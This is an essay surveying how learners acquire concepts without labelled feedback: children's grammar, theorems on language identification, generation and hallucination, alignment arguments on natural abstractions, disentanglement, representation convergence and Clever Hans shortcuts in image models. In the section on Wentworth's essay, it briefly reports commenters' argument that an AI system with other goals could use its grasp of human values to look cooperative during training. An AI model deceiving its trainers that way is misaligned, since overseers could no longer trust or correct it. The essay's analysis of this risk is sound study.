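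Practising regular plurals without correction reduced the six-year-olds' errors like "mouses" from an average of 2.25 out of six to 1.5. It increased the four-year-olds' errors from 2.54 to 3.27. The colour task had little effect on either age group.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for improvement. Each before-and-after comparison involved only about 15 children. The paper reports p < 0.02 for the younger group, but its test statistic (t = 1.761, with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.10. A different way of scoring the answers did show a significant decline.

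The results also don't show which mechanism was responsible. The children looked at pictures without hearing the plurals, so no spoken word contradicted their expectations. Ramscar and colleagues assume that the pictures brought the words to mind and that this produced prediction errors. Self-reinforcement, which Bröker and colleagues favour, could also explain the pattern. More than a decade later, it was still uncertain how much children gain from their own errors outside lessons. *Of Mouses and Mans*, by Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, investigated this question using irregular plurals.

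### Learning from what nobody says

Some mistakes have no single word like "mice" to compete with them. English speakers say "explain the game to me" but not "explain me the game", although "teach me the game" is fine. A child might notice that adults never say "explain me the game" and conclude that it is wrong. Linguists call this absence indirect negative evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how a child could learn a grammar without being corrected. Suppose a child is considering two grammars. The narrow one allows only "explain the game to me", and the broad one also allows "explain me the game". The child starts out 90% confident in the broad grammar, and expects that if both forms were allowed, adults would use "explain me" 20% of the time.

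The child then hears 20 sentences with "explain", all of the form "explain the game to me". The narrow grammar predicts this with probability 1. The broad grammar predicts it with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The child's confidence in the broad grammar is now

(0.9 × 0.012) / (0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The child's confidence in the broad grammar has fallen from 90% to about 9%, without anyone labelling a sentence as wrong. But if the child expected adults to use "explain me" only 2% of the time, the same 20 sentences would reduce that confidence only to about 86%, and it would take about 220 sentences to reduce it to 9%.

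This argument drops Gold's assumption that sentences can come in any order and with any frequency. If a presenter can delay a sentence for any length of time, the learner can't infer anything from its absence. The Bayesian child instead assumes that adults choose among the permitted forms with roughly predictable frequencies. The child also only has to be probably right, while Gold's learner has to succeed whatever the presenter does.

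The learner needs some idea of how common a form would be if it were allowed. Assuming only that sentences come at random would not be enough, because a presenter could draw strings of a's from a distribution in which strings longer than three letters turn up once in a billion draws.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Ramscar and colleagues quote, objects that explanations of this kind move the burden from the child's input back to the child. The child does need to know which absences to notice, because most possible sentences are absent from anyone's experience. MacWhinney searched recordings of speech to English-speaking children for questions like "Is the man who is running coming?" and found one in about three million utterances, but children do not conclude that such questions are wrong.

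A Bayesian learner can avoid rejecting such questions just because they are rare, since it would expect to hear few of them even if they were allowed. It still needs a reason to accept them. MacWhinney points to hundreds of related questions in the recordings, such as "Which is the dog that is clawing at the door?", which show that the verb at the front belongs to the main clause. A learner that generalises from these questions can accept a form it has almost never heard.

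Indirect negative evidence comes from the sentences a child hears anyway, so it is not feedback. It lets the child give up an overly broad rule, provided the child's assumptions about how adults talk are roughly correct.

### Generating sentences without knowing the language

Large language models learn mostly from text people have written, which contains many sentences but few labelled non-sentences. Gold's theorem might suggest that they should fail, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that an easier task is always possible. Their learner works in Gold's setting, but it has to produce strings from the language instead of naming the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and has not already been shown.

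The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The true language is on a list of candidates. The list may be infinite, but it must be possible to number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Every candidate is infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings.
- The learner can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate, but cannot ask whether it belongs to the true language.
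- The presenter eventually shows every string in the true language, and never shows an invalid one.

The learner gets no feedback on the strings it produces, and there is no limit on how long it may take.

Number sequences with a fixed step show the difference. Suppose some candidates start at a lowest number and go up forever, while others go on forever in both directions. A presenter can keep the learner from identifying the sequence by revealing lower and lower numbers, much as in Gold's proof. But a learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely say 11, 14 and 17, because every candidate containing 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

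For harder lists, no new string may be certain to belong to all the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method still works:

1. After t strings, take the first t candidates and discard any that lacks a string already shown.
2. Go down the remaining candidates, keeping each one that lies entirely inside all the remaining candidates before it.
3. Produce a new string from the last candidate kept.

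Suppose the true language is number 40 on the list. Any earlier candidate that does not contain all of the true language is missing a string that the presenter must eventually show, so the learner will discard it. The true language then lies inside every earlier candidate that remains, so the learner keeps it. Any later candidate the learner keeps lies inside the true language, so the last candidate kept can produce only valid strings. The learner never finds out when it has reached this point.

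The method as described requires the learner to know whether one infinite language lies inside another. The full algorithm instead compares larger and larger finite parts of the languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that if the list is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough, whichever language is the true one.

A learner can succeed in this sense while restricting itself to smaller and smaller parts of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition allows a learner to leave out some valid strings altogether. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether learners must trade variety for accuracy, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) took up. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work showed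 that covering a language broadly is harder than generating from it, and sometimes as hard as identifying it.

### Detecting hallucinations

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false. Karbasi and colleagues asked whether an automatic detector could learn to tell whether a model hallucinates. In their version of the game, each candidate "language" is the set of statements that would be true in some possible world. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether everything the model produces is true.

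They proved that a model's false statements can be detected from true statements alone only if the set of true statements can be identified from them too. The converse also holds, because a detector that can identify the set can check the model's statements against it. To see why detection requires identification, suppose there is a working detector. A learner can then treat each candidate set as if it were a model, and discard it if it lacks a statement already shown or if the detector finds false statements in it. Eventually, the first candidate that survives both tests is the right one.

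Labels change the result. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement, labelled as true or false, it can succeed with any list of candidates:

| Task | From true examples only | From true and false examples with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language | Only if the list meets Angluin's condition | Always |
| Generate new valid strings | Always, if every candidate is infinite | Always, if every candidate is infinite |
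| Detect whether a model hallucinates | Only if identification is possible | Always |

"Always" here means for any list of candidates that can be numbered. Karbasi and colleagues assume that the examples contain no mistakes, and they set no limits on time or computing power. They also leave out prompts, so the model has a fixed set of statements it can produce. They note that their results still hold if the examples come at random.

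Karbasi and colleagues argue that the theorems help to explain why training with human feedback has been so useful. This is a generous reading of the positive result. The detector in their proof flags a model only if it would produce a statement that someone has labelled false. The detector does not generalise from labelled errors to new ones, and it works because every statement is eventually labelled. Developers can label only a tiny fraction of what a model might produce. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a practical detector would need, and what happens if some labels are wrong.

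### Errors from error-free text

Researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can be expected to make such errors even if all their training text is true.

Their proof compares generating answers with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. The model counts as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If it misjudges a proportion m of the answers in the test, the rate at which it generates errors is at least

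2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often answers above the threshold appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's output. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If m is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, the model must err at least 38% of the time.

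The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the set of plausible answers is finite. It applies to any model, but is uninformative if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the answers above the threshold.

A second theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. If a fifth of the training examples are about birthdays that appear only once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all, and a calibrated model will get at least roughly a fifth of its answers wrong. The exact bound also subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Ignoring δ, the guaranteed error rate in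 this example is only about 8% with a million training examples, but about 18% with 100 million.

An earlier version of this theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a looser idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that framework is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that was not in Wikipedia.

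Someone who has seen a million birthdays, each labelled correct or incorrect, still can't work out a stranger's birthday, so missing labels are not the main problem in the birthday example. The model needs either the missing fact or a reason to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense because it would not match the distribution of its training text.

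Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but feedback can also teach it to guess. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model that was 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering, so it would score better by saying "I don't know".

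## Whether unlabelled data can single out the concept a designer means

If feedback can teach a model to guess, it can also teach other unwanted behaviour. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore hoped to rely less on feedback. An unsupervised learner might discover the concepts people use, such as "human" or "injury", by learning to predict the world. Its designers could then state a goal using those concepts instead of rewarding behaviour that looks right. The plan fails if the unlabelled data fit other concepts equally well, as the four cards fit both colour and shape.

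### Recognising scenes that contain humans

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues against relying on this hope in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay from a time when supervised methods dominated machine learning. He expects that if a system is rewarded for reproducing people's labels of which scenes contain humans, more capable versions will converge on those labels. They would also reproduce the labellers' mistakes, such as taking a shop dummy for a person, but designers can at least anticipate this.

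An unsupervised system might instead learn which scenes really contain humans. It could then be right where the labellers are wrong or where nobody could supply a label. But its training objective doesn't refer to humans, so designers can't tell from the objective which scenes the system will classify as containing humans. Christiano thinks the problem is worse for messier concepts such as "good" or "what Hugh wants", where Hugh is an imaginary user.

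Christiano gives several reasons for working with feedback instead. Assumptions about future unsupervised methods tend to be vague and are probably wrong, whereas researchers can experiment on existing methods now. Work on existing methods will be especially useful if powerful AI arrives soon. Developers may also still need supervised training, and therefore feedback, to get useful behaviour out of an unsupervised system, as they now do with language models.

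Christiano's argument is about how to do research. He expected major advances in unsupervised learning, including systems that learn a new word from very little data, and said that such progress should make people more optimistic about controlling AI. He also called it "a very reasonable hypothesis" that users will be able to give instructions in ordinary language and have them carried out correctly, but doubted that this was much more likely than not. Language models now follow many such instructions, usually with the help of feedback.

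### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a more hopeful argument in the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, though it starts with a difficulty. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees do, but nothing in it would be marked "tree". A similar simulation of people would contain their values, but nothing would mark where they were. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough, and the hard part is picking out the intended concept in the model.

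Yet many neural networks that learn without labels represent trees in a simple way, for example through the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A tree's height matters to someone across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because random motion in the air drowns out their effects. A system that can't keep track of every molecule will predict better if it keeps such summaries, so different learners in the same world should arrive at similar ones.

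Wentworth imagines alignment happening in two stages. First, a system trained for prediction ends up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth gives this a 70% chance. Developers then train the system on rough data about what people want, and it fits the data most easily by using the representation it already has. Wentworth puts the chance of this at 10–20% if the first stage succeeds. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and Wentworth's final estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

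The data in the second stage must be good enough to point to human values, but so noisy that the system can't do better by modelling how people produced it. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. Christiano's example shows why, because a capable learner with enough clean labels does best by predicting the labeller.

Commenters on the essay raised a more basic objection, that a system can learn a concept without making it a goal. A system with some other goal could understand human values very well and use that understanding to look cooperative during training, so better concepts might make deception easier. Wentworth also expected deception to be the main way the plan would fail, but thought it need not be deliberate, because people who keep whichever systems seem to work are selecting for that appearance. Another commenter pointed out that a good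 predictor would also learn what various groups say about values, and that if the training data consist of what people say, those concepts will fit the data better than the values themselves.

One reviewer agreed that learners share many concepts, but attributed this to the world and the learners' biases together. For example, anyone could form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", though it would hardly occur to a person looking at a photograph. Wentworth replied that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are probably natural abstractions. He was much less confident about human values, which vary more between cultures and are the concept designers most want to use.

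### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put part of this idea on a mathematical footing. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, but they may use different ones. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

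- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in the other.

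If Alice's latent Λ is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ. Only natural latents guarantee this, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be computable from each of them alone.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was the majority in the first, except when the coin is almost fair. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's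 majority side.

This supports Wentworth's claim that some concepts carry over between very different minds. But natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell don't show that human values are among them. The theorem guarantees only that some function translates Bob's latent into Alice's. Alice and Bob still have to find that function and work out which words refer to which latents, so the problem of pointing to a particular concept remains.

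### Rotating two factors

Machine-learning researchers have studied a precise version of the pointing problem. They assume that a few independent factors, such as an animal's size and wool length, generate each observation, such as a photograph of the animal. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor, so a change in size alone changes only one number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee such a representation unless the learner has suitable biases.

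Suppose that size z₁ and wool length z₂ are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Each new factor has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for normal variables combined in this way, zero covariance means independence. So the new factors are independent standard normal variables, just like the old ones. In a scatter plot, the animals form a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated.

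| Animal | Size and wool (z₁, z₂) | Rotated factors (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, woolly | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Large, shorn | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Small, woolly | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Small, shorn | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

One program might draw animals from their size and wool length. Another might start from the rotated factors and convert them back to size and wool length before drawing. Both would produce the same pictures equally often, so the obstacle is identifiability, as with Gold's theorem, and even an infinite collection of pictures could not show which program drew them. But shearing a large sheep changes one number in the first description and both numbers in the second. A designer who told a system to keep its first factor fixed would get sheep of constant size with the first description and sheep of varying size with the second.

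Simple rotation doesn't work for every distribution. If size and wool length are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scatter plot is a square, and turning it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, in which the new factors are no longer independent. The proof gets round this in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the proportion of animals with a lower value.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
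3. Rotate, choosing an angle at which every new number depends on every old one.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

An animal at (0.84, 0.84) in the square becomes (1, 1) after step 2 and (1.41, 0) after the rotation, and ends up at about (0.92, 0.50). The whole population still fills the square evenly. If g stands for step 1, h for step 2 and A for the rotation, the complete transformation is

f(z) = g⁻¹( h⁻¹( A h( g(z) ) ) )

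The theorem states that if z consists of two or more independent factors and has a probability density, then infinitely many reversible transformations f give f(z) the same distribution as z but make every factor of f(z) depend on every factor of z almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns a learner with no bias towards one description of the data over another, but real learners do have biases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem leaves out whatever structure real data have, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. For example, a network might learn to generate images of sheep more easily from size and wool length than from a mixture of the two. This works only if the learner's biases favour particular factors and those factors are the right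 ones for the data.

Independent component analysis, an older method, uses a bias to recover independent factors from unlabelled data. It assumes that the observations are linear mixtures of the factors, and that the factors don't follow bell curves. Under these assumptions, a learner restricted to linear transformations can find the factors by looking for independent outputs, because outputs that still mixed the factors would be dependent. Without the linear restriction, a learner could make mixed outputs independent too, so recovery is no longer guaranteed.

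Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether the biases of existing methods were good enough. They tried six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random starting points for each setting. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowledge of the true factors.

Some models did well, but no method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a bad setting often beat one with a good setting if it had a luckier starting point.

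A developer without labels would therefore need some other way to recognise the good runs. The researchers tried scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructed the images, and found no reliable connection with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one set of images, where labels were available, and reusing them elsewhere. Blind selection would do at least as well as a randomly chosen model about half the time. The chosen settings did so in these proportions of trials:

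| Where the researchers applied the chosen setting | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same images, same measure | 80.7% |
| Different images, same measure | 59.3% |
| Same images, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different images, different measure | 54.9% |

All of the models used the same basic network, and the images were much simpler than real scenes, so another design might do better. Even so, the result shows that labels can enter a supposedly unsupervised project through model selection. If developers train many models and keep the one that scores best against known factors, they have used a task signal to choose it. Lao recommends that researchers state which parts of their method work without labels and which depend on human supervision or data selection.

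In the same study, models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. Few of the models were well disentangled, though, so better disentangled ones might still need fewer.

### Whose knowledge has a method found?

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider how people could supervise systems whose answers they can't check. One option is to search inside a model, without using labels, for what it represents as true. They say this approach lacks identifiability guarantees. A language model can simulate a person with mistaken beliefs, so the search might find that person's beliefs instead of what the model itself represents as true. They compare this with Locatello and colleagues' problem of separating factors without supervision.

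The theorem concerns independent factors, whereas a model's knowledge and a simulated person's beliefs would agree on most questions, so it does not strictly apply. But in both problems, several answers satisfy the same training objective. Shah and colleagues put more hope in better supervision, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They think researchers are more likely to improve the feedback than to understand generalisation well enough to do without it.

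*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about attempts to read a network's internal variables. If any reversible remixing of the variables fits the objective equally well, a good fit doesn't show that the variables mean anything. The paper accepts that such a method might be enough for exploration, but for safety-critical uses it argues for identifiability theorems because they specify which assumption someone has to check.

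### A little extra information

A few labels can rule out the rotated description. If the learner knew that only the angle was in doubt, the sizes of the first two animals in the table would determine it, because only one direction gives both of them a size of 1. Real networks can mix factors in many more ways, so they need more labels, but a few fully labelled examples can still help.

Pairs of observations can help without labels. Suppose the learner sees each sheep before and after shearing, and knows that only one factor has changed. In the original description, shearing the large sheep takes it from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which fits because only the second number changes. In the rotated description, it goes from (1.41, 0) to (0, −1.41). Both numbers change, so the learner can reject that description.

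*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), also by Locatello and colleagues, proves a general theorem of this kind. The two observations in each pair must share some of their factors, and the shared set must vary from pair to pair so that every factor can be isolated. The factors must also produce the observations in a smooth and reversible way. Any model that matches the distribution of pairs under these constraints must separate the factors. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the method needs to know only how many factors changed in each pair, not which ones.

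In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues worked out when this kind of help guarantees disentanglement and when it doesn't. They did the same for two other kinds: labels for only some of the factors, and comparisons that show which of two observations has more of a factor.

Another approach uses an auxiliary variable, something the learner observes alongside the data, such as the date of each photograph. Suppose size always has a variance of 1, while wool length has a variance of 1 in summer and 4 in winter. The rotated factors are still uncorrelated in summer, but in winter each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A learner looking for factors that are independent in both seasons can therefore reject the rotated ones. Locatello and colleagues point to results by Hyvärinen and Morioka that use the structure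 of data over time to recover factors even when the mixing is nonlinear.

Assumptions about structure can help in a similar way. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) assumes sparse connections between hidden factors and observed variables, so each factor affects only some of those variables. If the assumption is true, this gives guarantees even for nonlinear data.

Dates and before-and-after pictures give the learner information that a shuffled pile of photographs lacks, though they are not a task signal. Children get plenty of this information because they see the same objects from one moment to the next and can change things themselves. But these methods don't show what each factor they find represents. The theorem about pairs leaves the factors' order and scale open, so someone still has to say which number means "size". The factors also have to be the ones the designer cares about. "Contains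 a human" might be a complicated combination of many factors, and separating them all would not show where to draw the boundary.

### Do different models learn the same thing?

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and training data should learn to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says this is happening as models become more capable. They argued that even image models and text models are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality.

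Researchers can test this by giving an image model 1,024 pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures that the image model places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten nearest pictures, the overlap is 30%. Unrelated models would average about 1%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the pictures with those between all the captions.

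*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations. CKA tends to rise when representations contain more numbers, even if they are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

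To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, measured how high the scores went by chance, and rescaled the real scores for 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but found little evidence that models are converging on the overall arrangement or on the distances between neighbours.

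Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The best match expected by chance across many layers depends on the models' features, and it can rise enough with model size to cancel a real increase. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They regard whether the overall arrangement converges as an open question.

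Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap in neighbours collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count only the ten nearest. Ten pictures are roughly the closest 1% of 1,024, but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion. The models seem to match on which pictures are broadly alike, but much less on fine distinctions.

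*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) presents evidence that models share more than small neighbourhoods. For each model, it links all the pictures into the tree with the shortest total length, then compares the trees. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links the trees share join a picture to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

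Some similarity may come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing about reality, so a high score alone isn't evidence that models represent reality in the same way. In the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

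Even if models converged perfectly, the rotation problem would remain. CKA and neighbour overlap depend only on how the items in a representation relate to each other, and rotation does not change those relations. A model that represents sheep by size and wool length would therefore get a perfect score when compared with one that uses the rotated factors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similarity between models doesn't determine what their representations are about.

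Convergence could still make it easier to point to the intended concept. If a model groups scenes as its designer would, it will tend to generalise from a few labelled scenes as the designer expects. But these studies mostly compare models with one another, and models can share a bias that their designers don't have. Designers also care about unusual cases, and averages over ordinary pictures can hide differences on those. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested finding the "tree" neuron in two networks trained on different data, then showing both networks borderline cases, such as petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. The commenter expected the networks to differ often on these.

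## Image models that are right for the wrong reasons

An image model can sort ordinary pictures correctly while relying on something irrelevant to the task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with its hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed its ability. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who did not know the answers. The horse had been responding to small cues in the questioner's posture.

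Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar flaw in an image classifier that had learned from labels (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019). It identified horses almost perfectly, but only because many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the same problem in models that learn without labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; journal version 2025).

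### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

An image model of this kind turns each picture into a list of numbers. To compare two pictures, it multiplies the matching numbers in their lists and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first responding to printed text and the second to shadows on the lungs. If one X-ray gets (3, 1) and another gets (4, 0.5), their similarity is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0.5 = 12.5, and 12 of that comes from the text.

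Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP to find out which parts of the pictures produce these numbers. It works backwards through the network, dividing each number among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose that 2.4 of the first X-ray's 3 comes from a label in the corner, and all of the second X-ray's 4 comes from a label in its own corner. The two labels together then account for 2.4 × 4 = 9.6 of the total similarity of 12.5. For pictures x and x′, the general formula is

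BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

where Φₖ is the kth number in the list, LRP divides it among the pixels, and ⊗ multiplies every share in one picture by every share in the other.

The method needs no labels, and researchers don't have to guess the flaw in advance. But the result depends on the rule for dividing up the credit, so it is more convincing when changing the suspicious feature also changes the model's accuracy.

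### Text on chest X-rays

The first experiment imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. The researchers combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 342 positive and 193 negative scans from a GitHub collection drawn from many sources. They ran the scans through PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the image model CLIP. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions, as the models in an earlier section matched a child's view with a parent's words. The researchers then used labels to train a simple classifier on the numbers PubMedCLIP produced for each scan.

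The classifier was 88.6% accurate on new patients, giving positive and negative scans equal weight. It got every NIH scan right, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative scans from GitHub. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19-positive scans as similar because of text printed on them. The classifier also used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Most of the negative training examples were NIH scans. Negative scans from GitHub had different marks, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

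However, the lack of feedback may not have caused this. Since every NIH scan was negative, training on the labels rewarded the classifier for telling the two collections apart. The researchers also did not test a supervised network on these scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had already trained networks on labelled scans, with positive ones from GitHub and negative ones from the NIH. Those networks also relied on printed marks, such as the letters that show left and right, and lost half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals.

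### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The second experiment did include a supervised network, which the researchers compared with CLIP and with two models that learn from pictures alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. These two models receive two copies of each picture, cropped and coloured differently, and learn to give both copies similar numbers. For each model, the researchers used labels to train one simple classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck and another to distinguish 16 kinds of fish.

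| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

BiLRP showed that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a written logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the other models' accuracy hardly changed. More than half of CLIP's mistakes were then other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. This is good evidence of unwanted generalisation, because CLIP's classifier followed an identifiable rule that worked on the original pictures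 and failed when the logo no longer distinguished garbage trucks from other trucks.

The fish results are harder to interpret. People often pose with certain fish, such as coho salmon, and BiLRP showed that all three models trained without labels responded more to the people than to the fish. Barlow Twins scored 83.1% on the full set of pictures but 75.6% on pictures that all contained people. However, every model, including the supervised one, did worse than on the full set both on pictures with people and on pictures without them. This could not have happened if the researchers had only divided the pictures in two. They had also changed how much each species counted, which must explain part of the decline.

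When the pictures contained people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins chose one of the six species most often photographed with people in more than 70% of their errors, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. The models trained without labels therefore seem to have relied more on the presence of a person, although the supervised network's errors also favoured those species.

### Better pictures and more missed defects

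The third experiment involved factory inspection. Defects are rare and varied, so manufacturers often train a detector only on pictures of good products and have it flag anything unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures how much a new picture differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar training pictures. They kept the five products on which it did best: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

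The detector missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out jagged edges and specks. Its F1 score, which falls when a detector misses defects or raises false alarms, dropped from 0.92 to 0.80.

The detector's score had included tiny differences all over the picture as well as the defect itself. Suppose a scratch adds 6 to the score, fine grain in the wood adds 5, and the detector raises an alarm at 9. The total is 11, so the detector catches the scratch. If the smoother pictures reduce the grain's contribution to 1, the total falls to 7 and the detector misses the scratch, even though the scratch is as visible as before.

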